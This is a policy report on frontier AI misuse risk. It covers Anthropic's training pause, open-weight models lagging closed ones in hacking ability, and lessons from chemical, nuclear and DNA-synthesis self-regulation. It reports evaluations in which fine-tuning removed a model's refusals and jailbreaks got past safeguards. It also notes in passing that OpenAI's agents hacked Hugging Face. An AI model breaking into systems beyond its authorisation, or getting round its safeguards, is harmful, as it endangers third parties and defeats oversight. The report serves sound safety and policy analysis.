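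According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and no incident had prompted the pause. The security work matters for misuse because someone who stole the parameters could run the model without its filters. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the pause if necessary.

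The decision went further than Amodei's position two months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but treated limits on the speed of progress as something companies would have to agree on. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By 2026, he believed even a year or two more could greatly reduce the danger.

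OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks, but only after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic acted without such an incident, so its delay is better evidence of voluntary caution. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The 2023 promise had offered some predictability on paper. Anthropic chose the timing and length of the November delay itself, and a rival could not have known in advance what would cause it or end it.

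It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic lost by the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, and would lose business mainly if the next one arrived late. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and sacrificed something important by doing so, and six weeks is arguably too short to show whether he was.

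The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how long this delayed the arrival of dangerous abilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median delay of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated delay is probably so short mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff could keep improving their methods while they waited.

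Another of Anthropic's measures could slow progress more, according to estimates from the same model. The company is experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the period when AI was speeding up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Neither figure includes the value of better security. If six weeks of security work prevented a thief from copying the next model, that could be worth far more than slowing progress by two or three days.

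## Downloadable models and developers who do not take part

Anthropic's training delay applied only to Anthropic. Less than four weeks earlier, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had put the parameters of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, online for anyone to download, run and alter. Moonshot has signed none of the White House pledges. *Open-weight* models like this one limit what other developers' safeguards can achieve, because an attacker whom one company turns away can use a model that nobody controls.

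### What a developer gives up

A developer must control a model's parameters to enforce filters and account bans, repair a broken safeguard or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Someone who has downloaded the parameters can run the model privately, unseen by the developer, and can pass on copies even if the developer deletes the original. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the developer's loss of these options as permanent.

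A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them with further training. OpenAI tested this before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while the model kept its other abilities. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many other open models, so an attacker may only need to find one.

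A developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or wait before releasing the parameters. Companies that build products on the model can add their own filters, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says they may need to, but an attacker running a private copy will not add any.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts the benchmark scores of old and new models on one scale. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high and counted the days between the two. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

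Moonshot released Kimi's parameters on 4 November, 64 days after closed models first reached that level of ability. No better open model had appeared by December, so the best downloadable model was then only as capable as closed models had been 93 days earlier. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for how long a filter can hold attackers back, because it measures how long only closed models had that ability.

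Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking ability. *Open-weight models*, a summary of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, includes an index that covers only cyber abilities. In October 2026, the top open model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, more directly, on 70 short hacking tasks and on breaking into simulated company networks. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared its findings with DeepSeek's own.

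| Who measured | Open model | Kind of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 at release, 3 by December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | The best open models from January to May 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated break-ins | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, some of them private | 8 |
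| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 2 |

The last two rows concern the same model. The shortest estimates probably understate how far open models lag, because developers tend to report the tests on which they do well and a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training. AISI's estimate may slightly overstate the lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up at hacking.

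The gap also depends on the task. Z.ai reports on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model found known software flaws slightly more often than Fable 5 did (84.5% against 83.8%). But it exploited flaws in 130 of 869 targets within six hours, while Fable 5 did so in 247.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a new closed model would enable ten successful attacks a month without a filter, and the filter prevents nine of them. If an equally capable open model appears after three months and the attackers switch to it, the filter will have prevented 27 attacks. With a gap of six and a half months, it would have prevented 58 or 59. After the switch, the filter still keeps the developer from being associated with the attacks, but it does little to protect victims. Filters on general-purpose models therefore delay misuse more than they prevent it. If every new closed model has a filter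 and open models stay three months behind, attackers will always be using capabilities that are about three months old.

Some attackers will have to wait longer because they lack the hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for an ordinary graphics card, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. Smaller models catch up later. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models within a year. If a share *h* of attackers must wait *G* months for a small model, while the others wait *g* months for a large one, a filter that stops *r* attacks a month prevents this many in total:

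*r* × [(1 − *h*)*g* + *hG*]

If *r* is 9, *g* is 3, *G* is 12 and a third of attackers lack hardware, the total is 54, twice the earlier figure.

However, people can overcome most of this barrier by paying to rent computers by the hour. AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude models. The need for hardware will not stop a criminal gang that demands ransoms of half a million dollars, though it may stop a teenager.

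Lack of skill is a more lasting obstacle, though models are weakening it. In July 2026, the two government institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole break-in in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models did so in six or seven (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The simulated network had no active defenders and its designers had built in a way through, so an attacker without skill would probably still fail against a well-run company.

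On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the most capable closed models managed to run their own code on the target for 20 of the flaws on average, while the open model Kimi K3 never did. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made it pointless to debate who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos.

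But the restricted model did not keep its lead for long. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Mythos Preview 57.2% on the same benchmark, and Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which it announced in August, four months after Mythos Preview. The two organisations ran the test somewhat differently, and Epoch AI's broader index puts GLM-5.3 further behind. If the scores are roughly comparable, though, Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders a head start of four to five months on this skill. That time was useful to Anthropic's partners, but in June the company had expected rivals to need another 6 to 12 months.

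### What open developers do about misuse

Of the open developers discussed here, OpenAI did the most thorough testing. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. The two were about equal on outside biology tests by SecureBio, and the altered model did worse than o3 at hacking. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

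OpenAI's second, weaker reason was that existing open models were nearly as good at biology as the altered gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger. Less than three weeks earlier, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, the company had warned that small improvements add up. If ten developers each release a model 5% more dangerous than the last, each can call its own contribution minor, but the tenth model is 63% more dangerous than the one they started from. OpenAI also compared the altered model with a fixed threshold, which avoids this problem.

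OpenAI also removed hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. This reduction had no obvious effect on the model's knowledge of biology. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well as a similar closed model trained on the full collections.

Chinese developers have generally reported less. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is not a neutral judge, since its announcement quotes the commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", but its testing method is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The result shows that DeepSeek had put little effort into refusals. It is less informative about determined attackers, who could also have removed the refusals from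 an American open model.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on openly malicious requests in CAISI's July 2026 assessment. It refused most of 30 requests with a clearly criminal purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards.

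Z.ai withheld the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let a few security partners work with the model first, which the company had not done before, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had restricted its release of Mythos Preview in a similar way, but for much longer, and it had filters ready when it opened up its next model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 after the release. It warned about the model's ability to find flaws but also advertised the model as the best available at finding them.

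*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how it tried to make its model slightly worse at hacking before releasing the parameters. The model's ability to exploit flaws had risen as Moonshot scaled up training, partly because the coding data included security material. The company removed this material from two stages of training. In an internal test, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but a model that still solves four out of five tasks is dangerous if misused. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the internal test.

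Moonshot says that it does not want its open models to advance the most dangerous hacking abilities available, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit rises whenever a closed developer releases a more capable model. It resembles a competitor clause, but Moonshot promises to keep its models less capable than its rivals' models, while OpenAI promises to keep stronger safeguards than its rivals. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the restrictive licence that Moonshot also attached to Kimi K3. A licence can influence businesses that fear being sued, but it has little effect on criminals.

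Meta was once the best-known American open developer. Its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind closed models when it came out in 2024. The test in Meta's safety framework is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. This is rather lenient for an open developer, because each dangerous model already in circulation makes it easier for the next one to pass.

### Biological design tools

People can download biological design tools as well as chatbots. These tools learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design new molecules or predict how a mutation will change an existing one. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 such tools, or about eleven, had any safeguard. They also cite an assessment that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open.

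Commercial incentives explain much of this neglect. Many of these tools come from university groups, which gain recognition when other scientists use and cite their work. These groups have no share price to protect, and few have staff to vet users. A safeguard that deters other scientists also reduces the use and citation that the groups value most. Some developers do take precautions, such as those of Evo 2, a model of DNA, who left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data.

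Biological design tools are usually much smaller than chatbots, so hardware is less of an obstacle to running them. Skill matters more, because a user has to know what to ask for, interpret the output and make the design in a laboratory. The tools are therefore more worrying in the hands of a trained biologist than a novice. A general-purpose model could narrow the gap between the two by explaining how to use the tools, which gives its developer another reason to filter biology requests even though it did not build them.

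### The case for openness

Open models also protect people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models had blocked their requests. AISI adds that organisations can run an open model without sending private data to a supplier, and that the supplier cannot withdraw it. Fable 5's customers lost access for almost three weeks in June, which could not have happened with a downloaded model. Some safety research also requires access to a model's parameters.

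Defenders and attackers do not benefit equally, though. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but not yet sent to users, so anyone with the model could have attacked people who were still waiting for the update. Open models help defenders most when defenders can install a fix before attackers can turn it into an exploit.

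Supporters of openness also argue that much of the information a model can provide is already public, so the added risk is small. The Active Site study supports this argument, since novices with a mid-2025 model did no better in the laboratory than novices with the internet. The case for gpt-oss was similar and fairly good. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the July results on Kimi K3 as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

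An open developer who gets this judgement wrong cannot correct it. If a closed developer discovers a dangerous ability a month after launch, it can add a filter that day, which limits the public's exposure to one month. If an open developer discovers the same ability, the exposure lasts as long as the model is useful to attackers, perhaps two years. The same small chance of error then carries 24 times the expected exposure. This matters little for a model well below the danger threshold, as gpt-oss seemed to be, but much more for one that can already exploit real software. For a model like that, delaying release longer and giving defenders access first would keep most of the benefits of openness.

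### What an open developer stands to lose

A developer earns nothing directly from downloads of its model, but it can make money in other ways. Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming service, and began doing so eleven days before it released the parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Nvidia gives away models in the hope of selling more chips, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) explains. Both strategies depend on many people adopting the model. *GLM-5.3* had more than 410,000 downloads in a month, and vetting each user would have greatly reduced that number.

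Developers of downloadable models also face less brand risk. An attacker who runs an altered copy on a rented computer leaves no record with the developer, so the developer has nothing to investigate or publish in a threat report. If investigators identify the model, the developer can point out that somebody else removed the safeguards.

Z.ai nevertheless has a lot to lose. By July 2026 the stock market valued it at $65 billion, up from $7 billion in January, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. In the earlier hypothetical example, protection against a catastrophic attack cost $50 million a year and was worth $24 million to the developer. The same protection would be worth only $2.6 million to a $65 billion company with a 5% chance of being blamed, and it would cost almost half of Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

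Governments could change this calculation more easily than customers could. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. If it barred American businesses from using models without certain safeguards, Chinese developers would lose customers whether or not anyone traced an attack to them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may well be right, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since it can charge high prices only while businesses cannot get similar results from a cheaper model that they control.

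Open models also make safeguards more expensive for the companies that adopt them. If Fable 5 keeps interrupting a security researcher's work, the researcher can download GLM-5.3 instead, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.3's predecessor, and may then use it for other work as well. As open models improve, each false refusal will lose these companies more business.

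## What happened in chemicals, nuclear power and DNA synthesis

Frontier AI developers have regulated themselves for only a few years, too short a time to show how well the arrangement lasts. American chemical makers and nuclear utilities each set up a self-regulation scheme decades ago, after a famous accident. DNA synthesis companies have voluntarily screened for dangerous orders since the 2000s. The nuclear scheme seems to have worked well and the early chemical one badly. Leading DNA synthesis companies now want the law to require all their competitors to screen orders too.

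### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

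The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in 1989 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started four years earlier. The association's members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

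To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used the reports that American plants must file on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care, and in 1996, 160 did. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity before adding them up. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, because those are the amounts of each that trigger emergency action after a spill. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release that year. In simplified form:

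relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. Without this adjustment, a large plant would look bad merely for being large.

Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because the difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. But that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss an effect. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, while the evidence that it slowed them down is weaker. The study measured only emissions, and members may have done better at preventing accidents or protecting workers.

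The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members sped up their reductions after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. The association could still have truthfully advertised the industry-wide cut as progress since Responsible Care began. The difference shows up only when members are compared with non-members, which is a reason for caution about the high scores that some AI companies earned on the White House commitments.

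King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. The association had never expelled a member for ignoring the codes and did not require outside inspections. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited how far the association could punish members. Companies with poor records could therefore join to improve their reputations without changing much. Membership might also help them in court, since they could claim to have followed accepted practice.

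That defence doesn't always work. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, though tugboats commonly went without one. The radio would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skipped a cheap filter might be negligent even if most of its competitors skipped it too.

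King and Lenox also compare chemical companies with fishermen. Fishermen who take too many fish soon have fewer to catch, so a fishing association has to curb overfishing. Pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their shared reputation, which a trade association can improve by advertising. AI misuse resembles pollution in this respect, because it harms developers mostly through public opinion and the politicians who respond to it.

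Later studies differ on how much the programme achieved. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar non-members' plants between 1988 and 2001, and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had defended itself by pointing to a modernised management system and a new security programme that outsiders would verify. King later took a more favourable view, reporting in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* newer evidence that participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

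He also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. Barnett and King found that it reduced the spillover of harm from participating companies to the rest of the industry. Both effects benefit shareholders, but the benefit to the public is less clear. If one company's accident hurts the others less, they have less reason to make sure that it operates safely. A scheme that protects the industry's reputation can therefore weaken the pressure on companies to improve safety.

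### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public and led the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to impose new requirements on plants across the country. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

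Each utility had strong reasons to care how the others ran their reactors, and Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. A second accident could have led the regulator to close reactors everywhere, and a utility cannot move a reactor or quickly replace it. American law also makes every operator contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers. Utilities also had little to gain from each other's misfortunes, since most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices. An AI developer, by contrast, may gain customers when a rival has a scandal.

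INPO regularly evaluates every plant and its head office, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. It also accredits training, analyses past incidents and helps struggling plants. Between visits, it collects data on everything from individual components to unplanned events. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says a utility can use these data to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a large enough gap, it gives the plant a written "area for improvement".

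The results also reach the chief executives, who control the budgets. Rees describes an annual private meeting at which INPO's president showed them each utility's name and latest grade. The chemical association also hoped that executives would shame one another into improving, but its members had graded themselves, so a poor performer could report good results.

Insurance probably made the grades harder to ignore. A reader commenting on Devanney's newsletter recalled that a utility that lost INPO's approval would also have lost its insurance, because the utilities partly owned the insurer. He said INPO used this threat in its early years to get a couple of chief executives fired, but he was remembering a book he could no longer find, so the details are uncertain. The evidence for a general link is firmer. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that insurers, credit rating agencies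 and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, not only on whether they meet the legal minimum.

INPO can also tell the NRC about a utility that refuses to improve. King and Lenox report that it has done so twice and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees calls the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO seldom needed to involve the NRC, but every utility knew that the NRC could close a plant.

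Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and no American power reactor has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island. But every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC was tightening its own rules during the same years. The case is good evidence that strict self-regulation is possible, but it doesn't show how much safety INPO added to what the regulator would have achieved alone.

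INPO is less independent than its record might suggest. When it described its governance to the NRC, its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, so the companies it inspected also governed it. It also works closely with the government. The NRC and INPO together prepared the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which describes American nuclear safety to other countries. INPO probably stayed strict because its members feared each other's accidents and the regulator had the power to act.

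Such closeness can cause problems. Kierans and colleagues cite a study that found Japan's system of nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures. An AI developer could similarly complete every test in its safety framework without asking whether the tests cover the most likely kinds of misuse.

### Whether insurers could do the same for AI

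Private insurers want to prevent accidents because they have to pay for them. They can inspect customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and fund safety research. But insurance also creates *moral hazard*, since people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard.

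The invented example of a catastrophic attack shows how this might work. There, a safeguard costing $50 million a year cut the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.02%, but was worth only $24 million to a developer with a 30% chance of being blamed and $100 billion to lose. Suppose the law now requires the developer to carry $300 billion of insurance and limits its liability to that amount. The fair premium is then:

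chance of an attack × chance of blame × amount insured

The premium would be $90 million a year without the safeguard and $18 million with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard to save $72 million a year. But if the insurer could not tell whether the safeguard worked and charged $90 million either way, the developer would save nothing on premiums. It would then have even less reason to buy the safeguard than if it were uninsured, because the insurer would bear the loss.

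The benefit therefore depends on how well the insurer can judge the risk. Trout collects cases in which insurers did this well, enforcing safety codes and auditing their customers, and others in which they underpriced risk to win business or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. He concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm in catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the customers, because market pressure is weakest there. A large attack carried out with the help of an AI model would be one such catastrophe. But attackers adapt to whatever safeguards an insurer requires, so past losses predict future ones less well than they do for machinery.

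Trout doubts that the market will provide this kind of insurance on its own. He recommends a law requiring a few leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because the developers would share each other's losses, they would have a financial reason to inspect each other, much as the utilities did. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer of which it was the sole owner, since that insurer would hardly be stricter than the developer itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although he states that his employer did not fund the research.

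In 2026, insurers covered some AI harms and excluded others. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that removes harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. Specialist firms, including Trout's employer, sell policies for AI products. But Trout says policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and Anthropic told investors in October that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The $300 billion policy in the example may therefore be unavailable at any price.

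The nuclear industry faced the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps operators' liability for an accident at the maximum insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues point out that this ensures victims get some money quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage itself.

Under nuclear law, an operator is also liable for harm caused by an intruder if the operator's security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should bear similar responsibility when someone misuses their systems. Such a rule would help because a developer could no longer avoid paying simply by blaming the user, but investigators would still have to find out which model the attacker had used.

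### DNA makers and their customers

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. This saves laboratory work, but someone might order the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2002, scientists showed that the danger was real by building poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups took the first steps to prevent misuse and, in the mid-2000s, developed software that companies could use voluntarily to screen orders.

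Screening software compares a DNA order with known dangerous sequences, and the supplier checks who the customer is. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* explains that an order therefore tells the supplier both what someone wants and who wants it. A misuse filter on an AI model usually has information only about what someone wants. DNA suppliers can also check customers more easily, since they have to take payment and ship to an address.

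Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and the consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That share is impressive for a scheme without legal force. Members commit to a common screening protocol that, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), closely mirrors voluntary US government guidance. Many of the companies began screening before anyone had used mail-order DNA in an attack.

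Low costs help to explain why some DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily. AEI lists several free screening tools, so the main expense is often the time experts spend investigating false alarms. SecureDNA, which provides one of these tools, says ordinary software flags many innocent orders because harmless organisms share sequences with dangerous ones. The cost of reviewing these orders has deterred some suppliers from screening. SecureDNA has an interest in emphasising this problem, since it offers an automated alternative. Suppliers pay for screening, while presumably almost all of the benefit goes to people who never order DNA.

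Suppliers outside the scheme matter more than their market share suggests. If companies with 80% of capacity screen orders, honest customers will usually be screened, but an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) therefore want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to prevent biological attacks. By 2030, they want more than 80% of companies, counted by number instead of capacity, to screen orders. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

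Suppose 80% of companies screen their orders and 90% of those would recognise a particular sequence. An attacker who picked a company at random would get the order through 28% of the time, and would otherwise have a good chance of being reported. An attacker who knew which companies did not screen would get it through every time. Keeping those companies' names secret therefore helps prevent misuse, but it also makes it harder for the public to see which companies screen.

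AI has made screening harder. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere found that screening software could miss dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned to have different sequences but probably the same function. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may now defeat many screening procedures unless those procedures are updated further. New techniques also let people assemble genomes from short pieces of DNA, so screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. Small machines that print DNA in a laboratory are another gap, and Monrad and colleagues believe nobody works full-time on securing them.

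### DNA makers ask for compulsory rules

American policy on screening has been slow and inconsistent. The government published a framework for federally funded researchers in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. That May, he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In June 2026, more than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that it was still unclear whether they had done so. The White House issued a new policy on 5 November.

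From October 2027, when a new national policy takes full effect, researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA only from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the older system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and check the screening services against them. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years.

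According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also covers machines that print DNA, which will have to reject any job that an approved screening service has not authorised. The policy adds outside checks and a serious penalty to a largely voluntary practice without requiring a new law.

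The government's power here comes from its funding, so privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimated that the federal government funds about 75% of American life sciences research and described the rest as a "25% risk gap". The gap could be smaller in practice, since suppliers that must screen federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. It could be larger, because an attacker is more likely than an honest scientist to choose a supplier that serves only private customers. A future president could also change the policy again.

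Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one in January that would have the commerce secretary require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Neither had become law when NTI wrote about them in mid-November. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reported in January that the European Commission had included screening in a biotechnology bill and that Britain would consider making it compulsory. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States.

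DNA makers have asked for compulsory screening. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that safety should not depend on "every company voluntarily choosing safety over revenue". He wants the same rules to apply to every company. A company that already screens would pay little extra, while competitors that don't screen would lose their cost advantage. For the same reason, large companies could support rules that small ones cannot afford. Hopkins lists industry capture of the regulator among the main policy challenges, though free screening tools reduce that risk.

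The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is welcome, but screening would cost their companies almost nothing. If a model gives an attacker good advice and a DNA company then refuses the attacker's order, the AI developer avoids a disaster through screening that another industry paid for. Some AI developers have supported a legal duty for DNA makers more readily than they have accepted legal duties of their own.

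### Five conditions for effective self-regulation

These industries differ in too many ways for us to tell which condition mattered most. Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, as AI developers might after a serious attack, but in the 1990s this did not make members of Responsible Care improve faster than other companies. A shared reputation therefore does not seem to be enough without inspections and penalties. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies three difficulties: poor performers join, members make little effort, and companies benefit from others' work. INPO dealt with all three by including every utility and checking what each one did.

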